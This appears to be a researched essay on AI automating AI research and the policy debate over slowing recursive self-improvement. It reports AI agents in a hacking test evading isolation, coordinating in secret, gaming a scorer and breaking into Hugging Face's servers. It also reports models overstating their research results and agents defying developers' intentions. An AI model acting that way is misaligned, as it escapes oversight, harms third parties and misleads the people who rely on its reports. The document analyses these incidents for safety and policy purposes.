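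METR thought that other factors probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of it by October 2026. METR had seen the data, but it calls the figure a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and its reasons are largely redacted. Measuring AI's share would require comparing Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that had gone through the same year without AI.

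METR and nostalgebraist could also both be right, because the situation in late 2025 may differ from that in October 2026. Reasoning training could have started the faster pace, and AI assistance could since have become the main thing sustaining it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR ruled out only one kind of compute. Training runs use some of a company's chips, but experiments use others. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a sensible company gives them more chips to test the ideas on. Tadepalli uses a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

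software progress ∝ labour^0.55 · (R&D compute)^0.45

With R&D compute unchanged, AI would have to make labour about 3.5 times as productive to double the rate of progress. If the company also doubles its R&D compute, AI only has to double labour productivity. AI then accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. Applying the 55% share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI.

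However, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not its accounts. How to divide credit for the speed-up also depends on the question. If Anthropic would not have bought or reassigned the chips without AI to use them, then AI caused that part of the speed-up too, and 80% may be fair. But Tadepalli's division is more useful to a regulator, who wants to know what would slow the process down. It implies that limiting R&D compute would remove much of the acceleration even if researchers kept all their AI tools.

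The size of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on safeguards. The policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Estimates of the speed-up run from 1.1 to 2.9, which is too imprecise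 to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so in practice the decision depends on who makes the judgment.

### What a doubling would require of researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. (Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.)

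Capability grows with training compute and with the efficiency of the methods that use it. If better methods supplied half of the earlier growth and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. If methods supplied two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for doubt about METR's numbers.

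Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods, so making methods improve 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more each month just to keep up the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, labour would have to be sped up perhaps tenfold, as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day.

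Anthropic's staff gave a similar number. In informal Slack polls in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's squaring step also assumes that experimental compute did not grow faster than before. If it grew in proportion to the help from AI, as Tadepalli expects, a gain of 2 to 3 times in methods would need only 2 to 3 times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The poll figures would then be several times too high. Whether Cotra or the sceptics are closer depends largely on how fast Anthropic's R&D compute grew.

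### What the companies count

Code output is easy to count but hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October, the company put the increase at more than 45 times by the third quarter, and Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed in September. The two multiples may not measure exactly the same thing. Still, if code volume tracked research progress, a jump that large within months would have shown up clearly in the capability index.

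Anthropic calls even the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Presumably no one would have spent that long on them without Claude. But in one of METR's *Notes*, a series of rough research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents have more than doubled what individual researchers get done.

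Surveys have their own problems. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what it would be without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in a similar survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that its own research had found that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

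Tests with a fixed goal give firmer results. In Anthropic's training-speed test, Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold speedup, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code is, so the comparison with a person on the same code is more informative than the 52-fold figure. AI has clearly passed human experts on this task, where a computer can time every attempt.

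Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment. It found 129 moments in real working sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave models each session up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. The suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

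This test makes the human easy to beat, because Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher had made a mistake. When Anthropic used 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. Based on these two results, a model would do better than researchers overall only if more than about two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were wrong turns. (At that share, winning 64% of the bad moments and 20% of the good ones comes to half of all moments.) Both models faced the same moments, so the rise from 51% to 64% does show that models are getting better at giving second opinions. It is much weaker evidence on whether a model could run the session.

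In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a broader set of measures: how much of AI R&D the AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so any tendency of Claude to overrate itself would inflate it, although a constant bias alone could not produce such a steep rise.

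OpenAI describes a similar change but puts more emphasis on what people still do. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announces that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, but people set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to scale up. OpenAI also warns that overall progress will probably not speed up as much as coding and experimentation have.

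In November, OpenAI published a second instalment, which tracks agent use, researchers' time, code, experiments and the company's own version of the capability index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used its data and Google's to estimate how long a task agents can complete with 80% reliability in everyday work. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. Naam's central estimates from actual use were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. When Naam matched the models on both sides of the comparison, the gaps shrank to factors of 33 and 41.

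Those gaps remain enormous, but they don't show that the benchmarks are wrong. Everyday requests are often vague, and some may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. An agent that completes a three-day task half the time can also be very valuable to a researcher who starts ten such tasks at once, but it is a poor substitute for the researcher, who has to find out which attempts worked. Anthropic, the company with the strongest reported acceleration, has not published comparable data, so Naam could not include it.

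### Research without an answer key

In an Anthropic safety project of April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, for about $18,000, although their solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

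Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested models on work closer to what frontier researchers do. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether models can invent one.

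This is only one task, and the comparison favours humans because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, while most human attempts at a new training method presumably fail too. A fairer comparison would give the same brief and budget to a group of researchers and see how many got past 15%. The exaggerated write-ups are harder to excuse. A research organisation can tolerate many failed ideas if it hears about the failures, but agents that report them as successes use up human attention, which is already scarce.

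Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar division of abilities. Agents did all the engineering on two research questions that human researchers had already answered in work that was still unpublished. Those researchers then rejected both of the agents' results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that agents can complete the engineering without adequately answering the research question.

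METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon of about four minutes. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached twelve hours, and the doubling time had fallen from seven months to about four. Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

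Equal multiples on this scale do not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If anything, this makes the recent doublings more impressive than the early ones. But a straight line on the time-horizon chart is weak evidence about future progress, because nobody has measured how quickly difficulty rises for longer tasks.

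Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". They added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. Very long tasks are costly to time, so METR has to estimate how long a person would need. Open-ended tasks cannot be checked automatically, so experts have to grade them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), capabilities on checkable tasks kept rising exponentially. However, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

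The best-established gains are thus on tasks that someone else has defined and a computer can grade. Epoch AI found the same pattern across developers. The three measures on which it saw acceleration were mostly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning has a clear signal. But METR reported in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests of a popular coding benchmark. Evidence on how well models choose problems, tell a promising result from a lucky one, or know when to give up comes only from small samples, AI judges and anecdotes. Those samples mostly show models well behind good researchers, but they are too limited to show how fast the gap is closing.

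### The extrapolation to 2027

Soon after METR's assessment appeared, Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. Cotra reached a similar date for superintelligence, assuming the acceleration compounds. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, used Anthropic's data on AI-led research to project that Claude would lead the work by mid-2027 and that the work would be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

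Anthropic's two published figures, under 1% in February and 26% in August, are consistent with many possible dates for handing all the work to AI. A straight line through them reaches 100% around February 2028. An S-shaped curve, which new technologies often follow as they spread, passes 99% by about June 2027. Both projections assume that the last quarter of the work will be as easy to hand over as the first, but a company naturally begins with the projects that suit AI best. Even 100% would not be full recursive self-improvement if people still chose the projects.

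The capability index is a more direct test. If better models were increasingly speeding up the development of their successors, the line should bend upwards after October 2025. As far as nostalgebraist can tell from sparse and noisy public data, it is roughly straight, though steeper than before. Cotra's argument about harder ideas weakens this objection, because even a straight line requires AI to contribute more each month as the easy gains run out. But a straight line does not lead to full RSI within a year. That would require AI's help to grow faster than the remaining ideas get harder, and the data do not yet show this.

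There are still reasons to take the early dates seriously. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. Recent speed-ups have also been larger than expected. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But even OpenAI, which has strong reasons to be optimistic, aims for an automated researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. METR's forecast of 99% automation by about 2032, which Kwa made in February 2026, predates most of this evidence.

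Full RSI in 2027 is therefore possible, but the measurements don't justify expecting it by default. They show that AI has greatly sped up the execution of research, but the early dates also require AI's research judgment to improve as quickly. A few inexpensive results would be better evidence about its judgment than another year of coding benchmarks. For example, METR could report the first AI-designed evaluation that its own staff want to use, or Epoch AI could repeat its test on the latest models with a method that none of them has seen.

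## Why rapid self-improvement could outrun oversight

The argument for slowing AI research depends on the possibility that models might improve faster than people can find and correct their flaws. Research could become dangerously fast in this way without being fully automated or explosive. The argument has six premises, some much better supported than others.

### 1. Capabilities could advance faster than developers can test them

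Before a developer can trust a model, its staff have to find out what the model can do, look for misbehaviour, fix what they find and test again. Suppose this takes two months. They finish well before the next model if one arrives every six months, but if one arrives every month, two newer models are already in use by the time they finish. Fist and Khan cannot rule out that automated research would bring jumps as large as Claude Mythos Preview's in cybersecurity every week, or even every day. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, expects development times to shrink from months to seconds. The argument does not need this claim, which is hard to reconcile with training runs that can take months.

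Automation also changes what people check. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to reduce the human role until people mostly read the results and reports that AIs produce. People would then depend on those reports being honest, but the models in Epoch AI's research test overstated their results. OpenAI itself warns in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) that careless RSI could leave people "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand".

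Sceptics reply that the feedback is too weak for this. Naam (2026) calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that even if AI takes over every task that someone can specify, people will still do the work between those tasks. He welcomes this human bottleneck because it leaves enough points at which people can oversee the process.

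Naam's calculation is a good objection to an intelligence explosion, but testing can also fall behind steady progress, and Naam still expects AI to advance far faster than almost any other technology. Narayanan's point is harder to answer, but a bottleneck costs money, and a company that could safely remove it in 95% of cases would be tempted to remove it in all of them. Narayanan accepts that "full RSI" could break the balance and considers it a better target for regulation than compute thresholds.

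The premise would also fail if AI sped up testing as much as it speeds up research. Automated monitors can already read far more than people can. But someone still has to judge whether the monitors work, and AI has been slowest to take over that kind of judgment.

### 2. Misalignment could carry over from one model to the next

A model that helps build its successor may write the training data, the code or the tests that decide which version is better. If it pursues something its developers did not intend, it could pass that flaw to its successor through any of these. Anthropic fears that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound in this way, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

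Misbehavior compounds across generations of models if each generation adds more than developers correct, much as the reaction in Yudkowsky's reactor grows if each fission triggers, on average, more than one other. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000. If each generation multiplies that rate by 1.5, the rate is about 11 times as high after six generations. If corrections outweigh what each generation adds, and the rate is multiplied by 0.7 instead, it falls to about one in 85,000. Even then the danger could grow, because a more capable model can do more harm with each failure and may be better at hiding it.

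Capable models might also correct safety problems themselves. OpenAI plans to build an automated researcher, work with it on alignment and find ways to keep people in the loop. Clune argues in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that researchers can use recursive self-improvement to make AI development safer. Anthropic thinks sufficiently aligned models might find solutions people have missed, or be wise enough to halt development if they found none.

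The hope that AI can help with alignment research has some experimental support, since Anthropic's agents beat two human researchers on a safety problem in April. But a computer could score the answers to that problem, and much alignment work can't be scored that way. If a model reports that its successor is safe, people need a way to check the report without relying on the model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI's help. The plan could work, because people can test some proposed fixes without trusting the model that proposed them. But they would need to know which fixes they can test that way, and do the rest of the work themselves.

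### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Amodei cites this incident and AI's growing role in AI research as his two reasons for slowing down. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and records. METR published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

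The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI wanted each to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve.

Within hours, the agents could produce the right answers without solving the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to also check their methods, so they tried to make the cheating look legitimate. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent coordinated hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The effort was useless because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked their methods.

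According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data and login credentials. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its products or customer data, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal.

OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance of this, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI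 did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

This is strong evidence that a leading developer can fail to oversee its models, but weaker evidence that capabilities have outrun the available methods of oversight. OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company found that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The agents also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products. In a later test, ChatGPT's standard setup made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. Much of the failure therefore came from leaving safeguards off. Faster development might make such omissions more common, but the evidence does not show that it caused this one.

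The investigation better supports the idea that people are falling behind. A single week's records were too much for three specialists to read themselves, so METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable".

The incident also shows that current training can produce a model that pursues a test score far beyond what its developers intended. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced some elaborate cheating. But people were training the model, and the agents were taking a test rather than building a successor, so the incident cannot show whether misalignment grows from one generation to the next. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. Some agents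 refused to take part.

METR did not investigate several matters, including OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the earlier incidents during training. These would bear on whether the same thing could happen again.

Amodei goes further and worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. That forecast assumes that defences will improve more slowly than attacks, which the incident cannot establish. Amodei has better evidence for refusing to treat the incident as one company's failure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents defying their developers' or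 users' intentions.

### 3. Outsiders may not know about the strongest models

The main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release. Fist and Khan note that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. This delay matters more when progress is faster. If software efficiency doubles every year, a model kept internal for three months is about 19% more efficient than the public one. If efficiency doubles every three months, the internal model is twice as efficient.

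Outsiders also depend on Anthropic for evidence. According to Salvaggio, the company said it redacted METR's most useful evidence of acceleration because that evidence might help other companies develop similar techniques. That may well be true, but it means the public knows least about the methods that speed up research the most.

Internal use has safety advantages, though. It gives a company time to test a model before millions of people can misuse it, and secrecy about a new method may keep less careful developers from copying it. A company can also keep a model off the market without keeping it secret. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could repair their software, and the US government has a 30-day early-access programme. Fist and Khan cite both as ways for defenders to get ahead of attackers.

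But such programmes help only with models that a company chooses to share. Hugging Face could not prepare for a prototype it had never heard of. OpenAI also used weaker safeguards for internal use than for external use, which made internal use more dangerous in this case.

### 4. Laws and institutions move more slowly than the research

AI models learned to program well in only about four years. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions over that time to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Arms control is even slower, and Anthropic points out that the world took decades to build the verification systems for earlier treaties and the trust behind them.

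The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best case against this worry. It separates inventing AI methods from developing products and from people and businesses adopting them. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a burst of invention does not cause equally sudden effects. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They recommend making society more resilient, and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

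The essay is convincing about hospitals, schools and factories, which have to reorganise before AI can change much. Anthropic agrees that extra intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. But some harms do not depend on adoption. Hugging Face didn't need to buy or install anything for OpenAI's agents to reach its servers, and the attack took only days. Biological weapons are an intermediate case. AI can already design working viral genomes, as Fist and Khan note, but an attacker still has to make the virus and release it.

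AI companies are an exception to slow adoption. Anthropic went from writing almost all its code by hand to having Claude write most of it in little more than a year. A government could therefore accept Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for jobs and economic growth and still need to make rules on cyberattacks and AI companies' internal research much faster.

### 5. Competition stops any one developer from slowing down

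Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mainly let others take the lead. People inside the companies feel the conflict between slowing down and staying ahead. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the risks and hoped for a slowdown just as the company was describing how far it had automated its own work. Rivalry between countries adds to the pressure. Goldstein considers China perhaps the greatest obstacle to any agreement and criticises Anthropic for never mentioning it in *When AI builds itself*.

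Yet both companies have slowed down on their own. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues that competition can reward caution. Job candidates who choose Anthropic for its safety practices tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies become more interested in the same practices.

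The usual claim that competition prevents any delay is evidently too strong, but competition does seem to keep delays short. In a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can set a company back and still make almost no difference to the risk. Lifland's modelling suggests that this one will postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, since Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

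Commercial pressure also affects who should set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning about a commercially driven race but observes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, even if Amodei is sincere. The warning may still be true, but Anthropic's commercial motive is a good reason not to let the leading company set the pace for everyone.

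### 6. Developers would use extra time to reduce the risk

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the basic case for restraint, which is that in some realistic scenarios humanity dies or loses all its power unless alignment researchers get more time to work. More time helps only if they can use it to make progress. Amodei thinks they could not have done so in 2023, when people were already calling for a pause, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Studying those models would have taught researchers little about these dangers.

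Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can reproduce a failure, look for its cause and test a repair. Amodei calls the models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two for alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. It would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

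On its own, this reasoning could justify postponing a slowdown for ever, because next year's models will probably teach researchers even more. It works only if models go through a period when they are capable enough to reveal the problems but not yet to cause irreversible harm. The Hugging Face incident suggests that this period has begun, because the agents misbehaved in elaborate ways and left a huge record for researchers to study, but did little damage. Nobody knows when the period will end, which is a reason to slow down early.

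But a company could spend a pause designing its next model instead of doing useful work, and Anthropic warns that less cautious developers could use the time to catch up. Delay also harms people who need new treatments. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

OpenAI's pause is an encouraging example. The company moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and it now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. Most of this closed gaps that the incident had exposed, so it is better evidence that extra time helps with security than that it helps with the harder problem of alignment. Extra time is easiest to justify when a developer states what work it will do and lets someone else check that the work was done.

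Some critics think Amodei is asking for far too little. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI R&D as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this analogy, the driver ought to stop, but Amodei seemed to propose slowing to 50. After Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, Häggström changed the 50 to 85.

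Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, and believes developers can build AI safely. The disagreement over a stop is mostly about how hard alignment is, which current evidence cannot settle. However, the proposed delays are too short even by Amodei's own standard. His argument depends on gaining a year or two, but Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait after every new model would postpone the full automation of AI R&D by about two weeks.

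### Losing control and concentrating power

The argument so far is mainly about loss of control, in which AI systems do something nobody intended and people cannot stop them. Many people also fear a concentration of power, in which AI does exactly what its owner wants and nobody else can restrain the company or state that owns it. Perfect alignment with the owner's wishes would solve the control problem but could make the concentration of power worse.

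Fist and Khan suggest that a company whose internal models were far ahead of those available to the public could gain a large advantage in hacking or persuasion, or great economic power. They admit this is speculative for AI, but give precedents for companies abusing their power, such as the United Fruit Company's successful lobbying for a coup in Guatemala.

If only a few well-guarded companies have the strongest models, there are fewer places where something can go wrong, but those companies become more powerful. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. But competition also makes it hard for any company to slow down.

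The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quotes, proposed a rule to deal with both problems. The company with the best model could not use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. Howard reasons that the frontier would then stop advancing. That does not follow, because a rival could use the best model to build a better one. The rule would spread power more evenly, but it might not slow anything down. (Howard would rather open self-improvement to everyone than slow it.)

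Amodei's position combines the two fears. His reasons for slowing down are mostly about control, but one of his main reasons for not stopping, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, is about power. Someone who thought nobody could control such a system would care much less about which country built it. A slowdown that kept today's leading companies in the lead would do little to reassure someone who mainly feared their power.

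### Whether the risk justifies slowing down now

In an assessment for the Institute for Progress, Fist and Khan argue that the US government should prepare the option of slowing AI without using it yet. They find that the evidence does not show when AI will fully automate AI R&D, though a dramatic acceleration becomes more likely as companies get closer. They regard the risks as plausible but hard to evaluate, and think slowing AI now would be drastic given its potential benefits. They favour "low-regret" measures that would be worthwhile even if the danger proved small, such as greater transparency about automated research, more expertise in government and better defences against attack.

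Fist and Khan's case for preparing early is partly political. If a dangerous acceleration caught governments by surprise, public pressure could lead to crude rules, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also deprive the rest of the economy of new computing power. If slowing became necessary, they would restrict only the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks. Companies would have incentives to move people and chips to other uses of AI, or to work that makes further automation safer. They argue that innovation as a whole need not slow down.

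This fits the evidence better than either alternative, because the premises make a stronger case for being able to slow down than for stopping immediately. However, one of the plan's goals is to extend the American lead in AI, which would give the United States more time to manage the risks. A reader commented that this seems to require more of the capability research that the plan might later restrict. The government could instead extend the lead by limiting China's access to chips, but that could make cooperation with China harder.

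The plan also depends on thresholds that nobody has set. Fist and Khan themselves ask how long policymakers would have to decide if progress stays exponential. The dispute over whether Anthropic's research had already doubled in speed suggests the measurements will still be uncertain when policymakers have to decide. A government that insists on an undisputed figure before slowing AI development will probably act too late.

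## What companies, employees and governments have called for

Fist and Khan want governments to prepare the option of slowing AI, the mildest of four demands that companies, employees, governments and campaigners made in 2026. The other three were that developers slow down immediately, limit their use of AI to build better AI, or stop using it for that purpose entirely. Press reports often describe all four as calls for a pause, which makes their supporters look more united than they are.

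These proposals would have different effects on a company whose agents run most of its experiments. If governments only built the option to slow AI development, they would develop ways to measure and check the company's progress, and perhaps legal powers, while the company carried on as before. Slowing now would mean that its models improved less quickly, perhaps because it trained them later or tested them for longer. A limit on RSI would restrict how the company does research, so it might have to put people back in charge of choosing experiments, but it could still buy more chips and train a larger model. A prohibition would ban RSI altogether, however the law defined it.

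A company could obey a limit on the speed of AI progress and still hand all its research to AI, or give up its research agents and still advance quickly for a while by spending more on compute. People who mainly fear that humans will stop understanding how models get built should therefore prefer a limit on recursive self-improvement, while those who mainly want laws and defences to catch up should prefer a limit on speed.

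### From the 2023 letter to Anthropic's offer

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. No leading developer paused. The letter did not explain how to measure a model's power, and its limit applied whether people or AI had done the research.

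Companies later began to single out automated research. In December 2025, OpenAI described RSI as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, in which Favaro and Clark argue that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and systems existed to verify it.

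Scientific American reported that Anthropic thinks AI companies should be ready to slow down. That is closer to Anthropic's text, which did not ask anyone to stop, than two other accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause", and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described a call on the major laboratories to decelerate or pause.

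The offer required nothing of Anthropic in June, because nobody had built the verification systems it depended on. Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they do not propose answers or define "near the frontier". If that phrase includes Chinese developers who are some months behind, a refusal by just one of them would release every American company from the bargain. Still, the offer is unusual because, as a contributor to Lawfare points out, a market leader had publicly declared itself ready to halt work on its most lucrative products. The offer also gave governments a fairly clear idea of what they would need to build to hold Anthropic to it.

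Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed plans for government in the same month. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that outside assessors test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, summarises the four risks that would let the state block or reverse a model's deployment: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The plan thus treats automated research as a danger in its own right. But the power to block deployment does little about models that a company never intends to sell, and such models could do the most to build their successors.

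OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, focuses on measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. These measurements would help a government decide when to slow AI development, but would not by themselves slow it.

### The employees' request

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn that automated research could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that industry, government and society may need a way to gain time. Their only request is that the US government support international work on the technical tools and forms of governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

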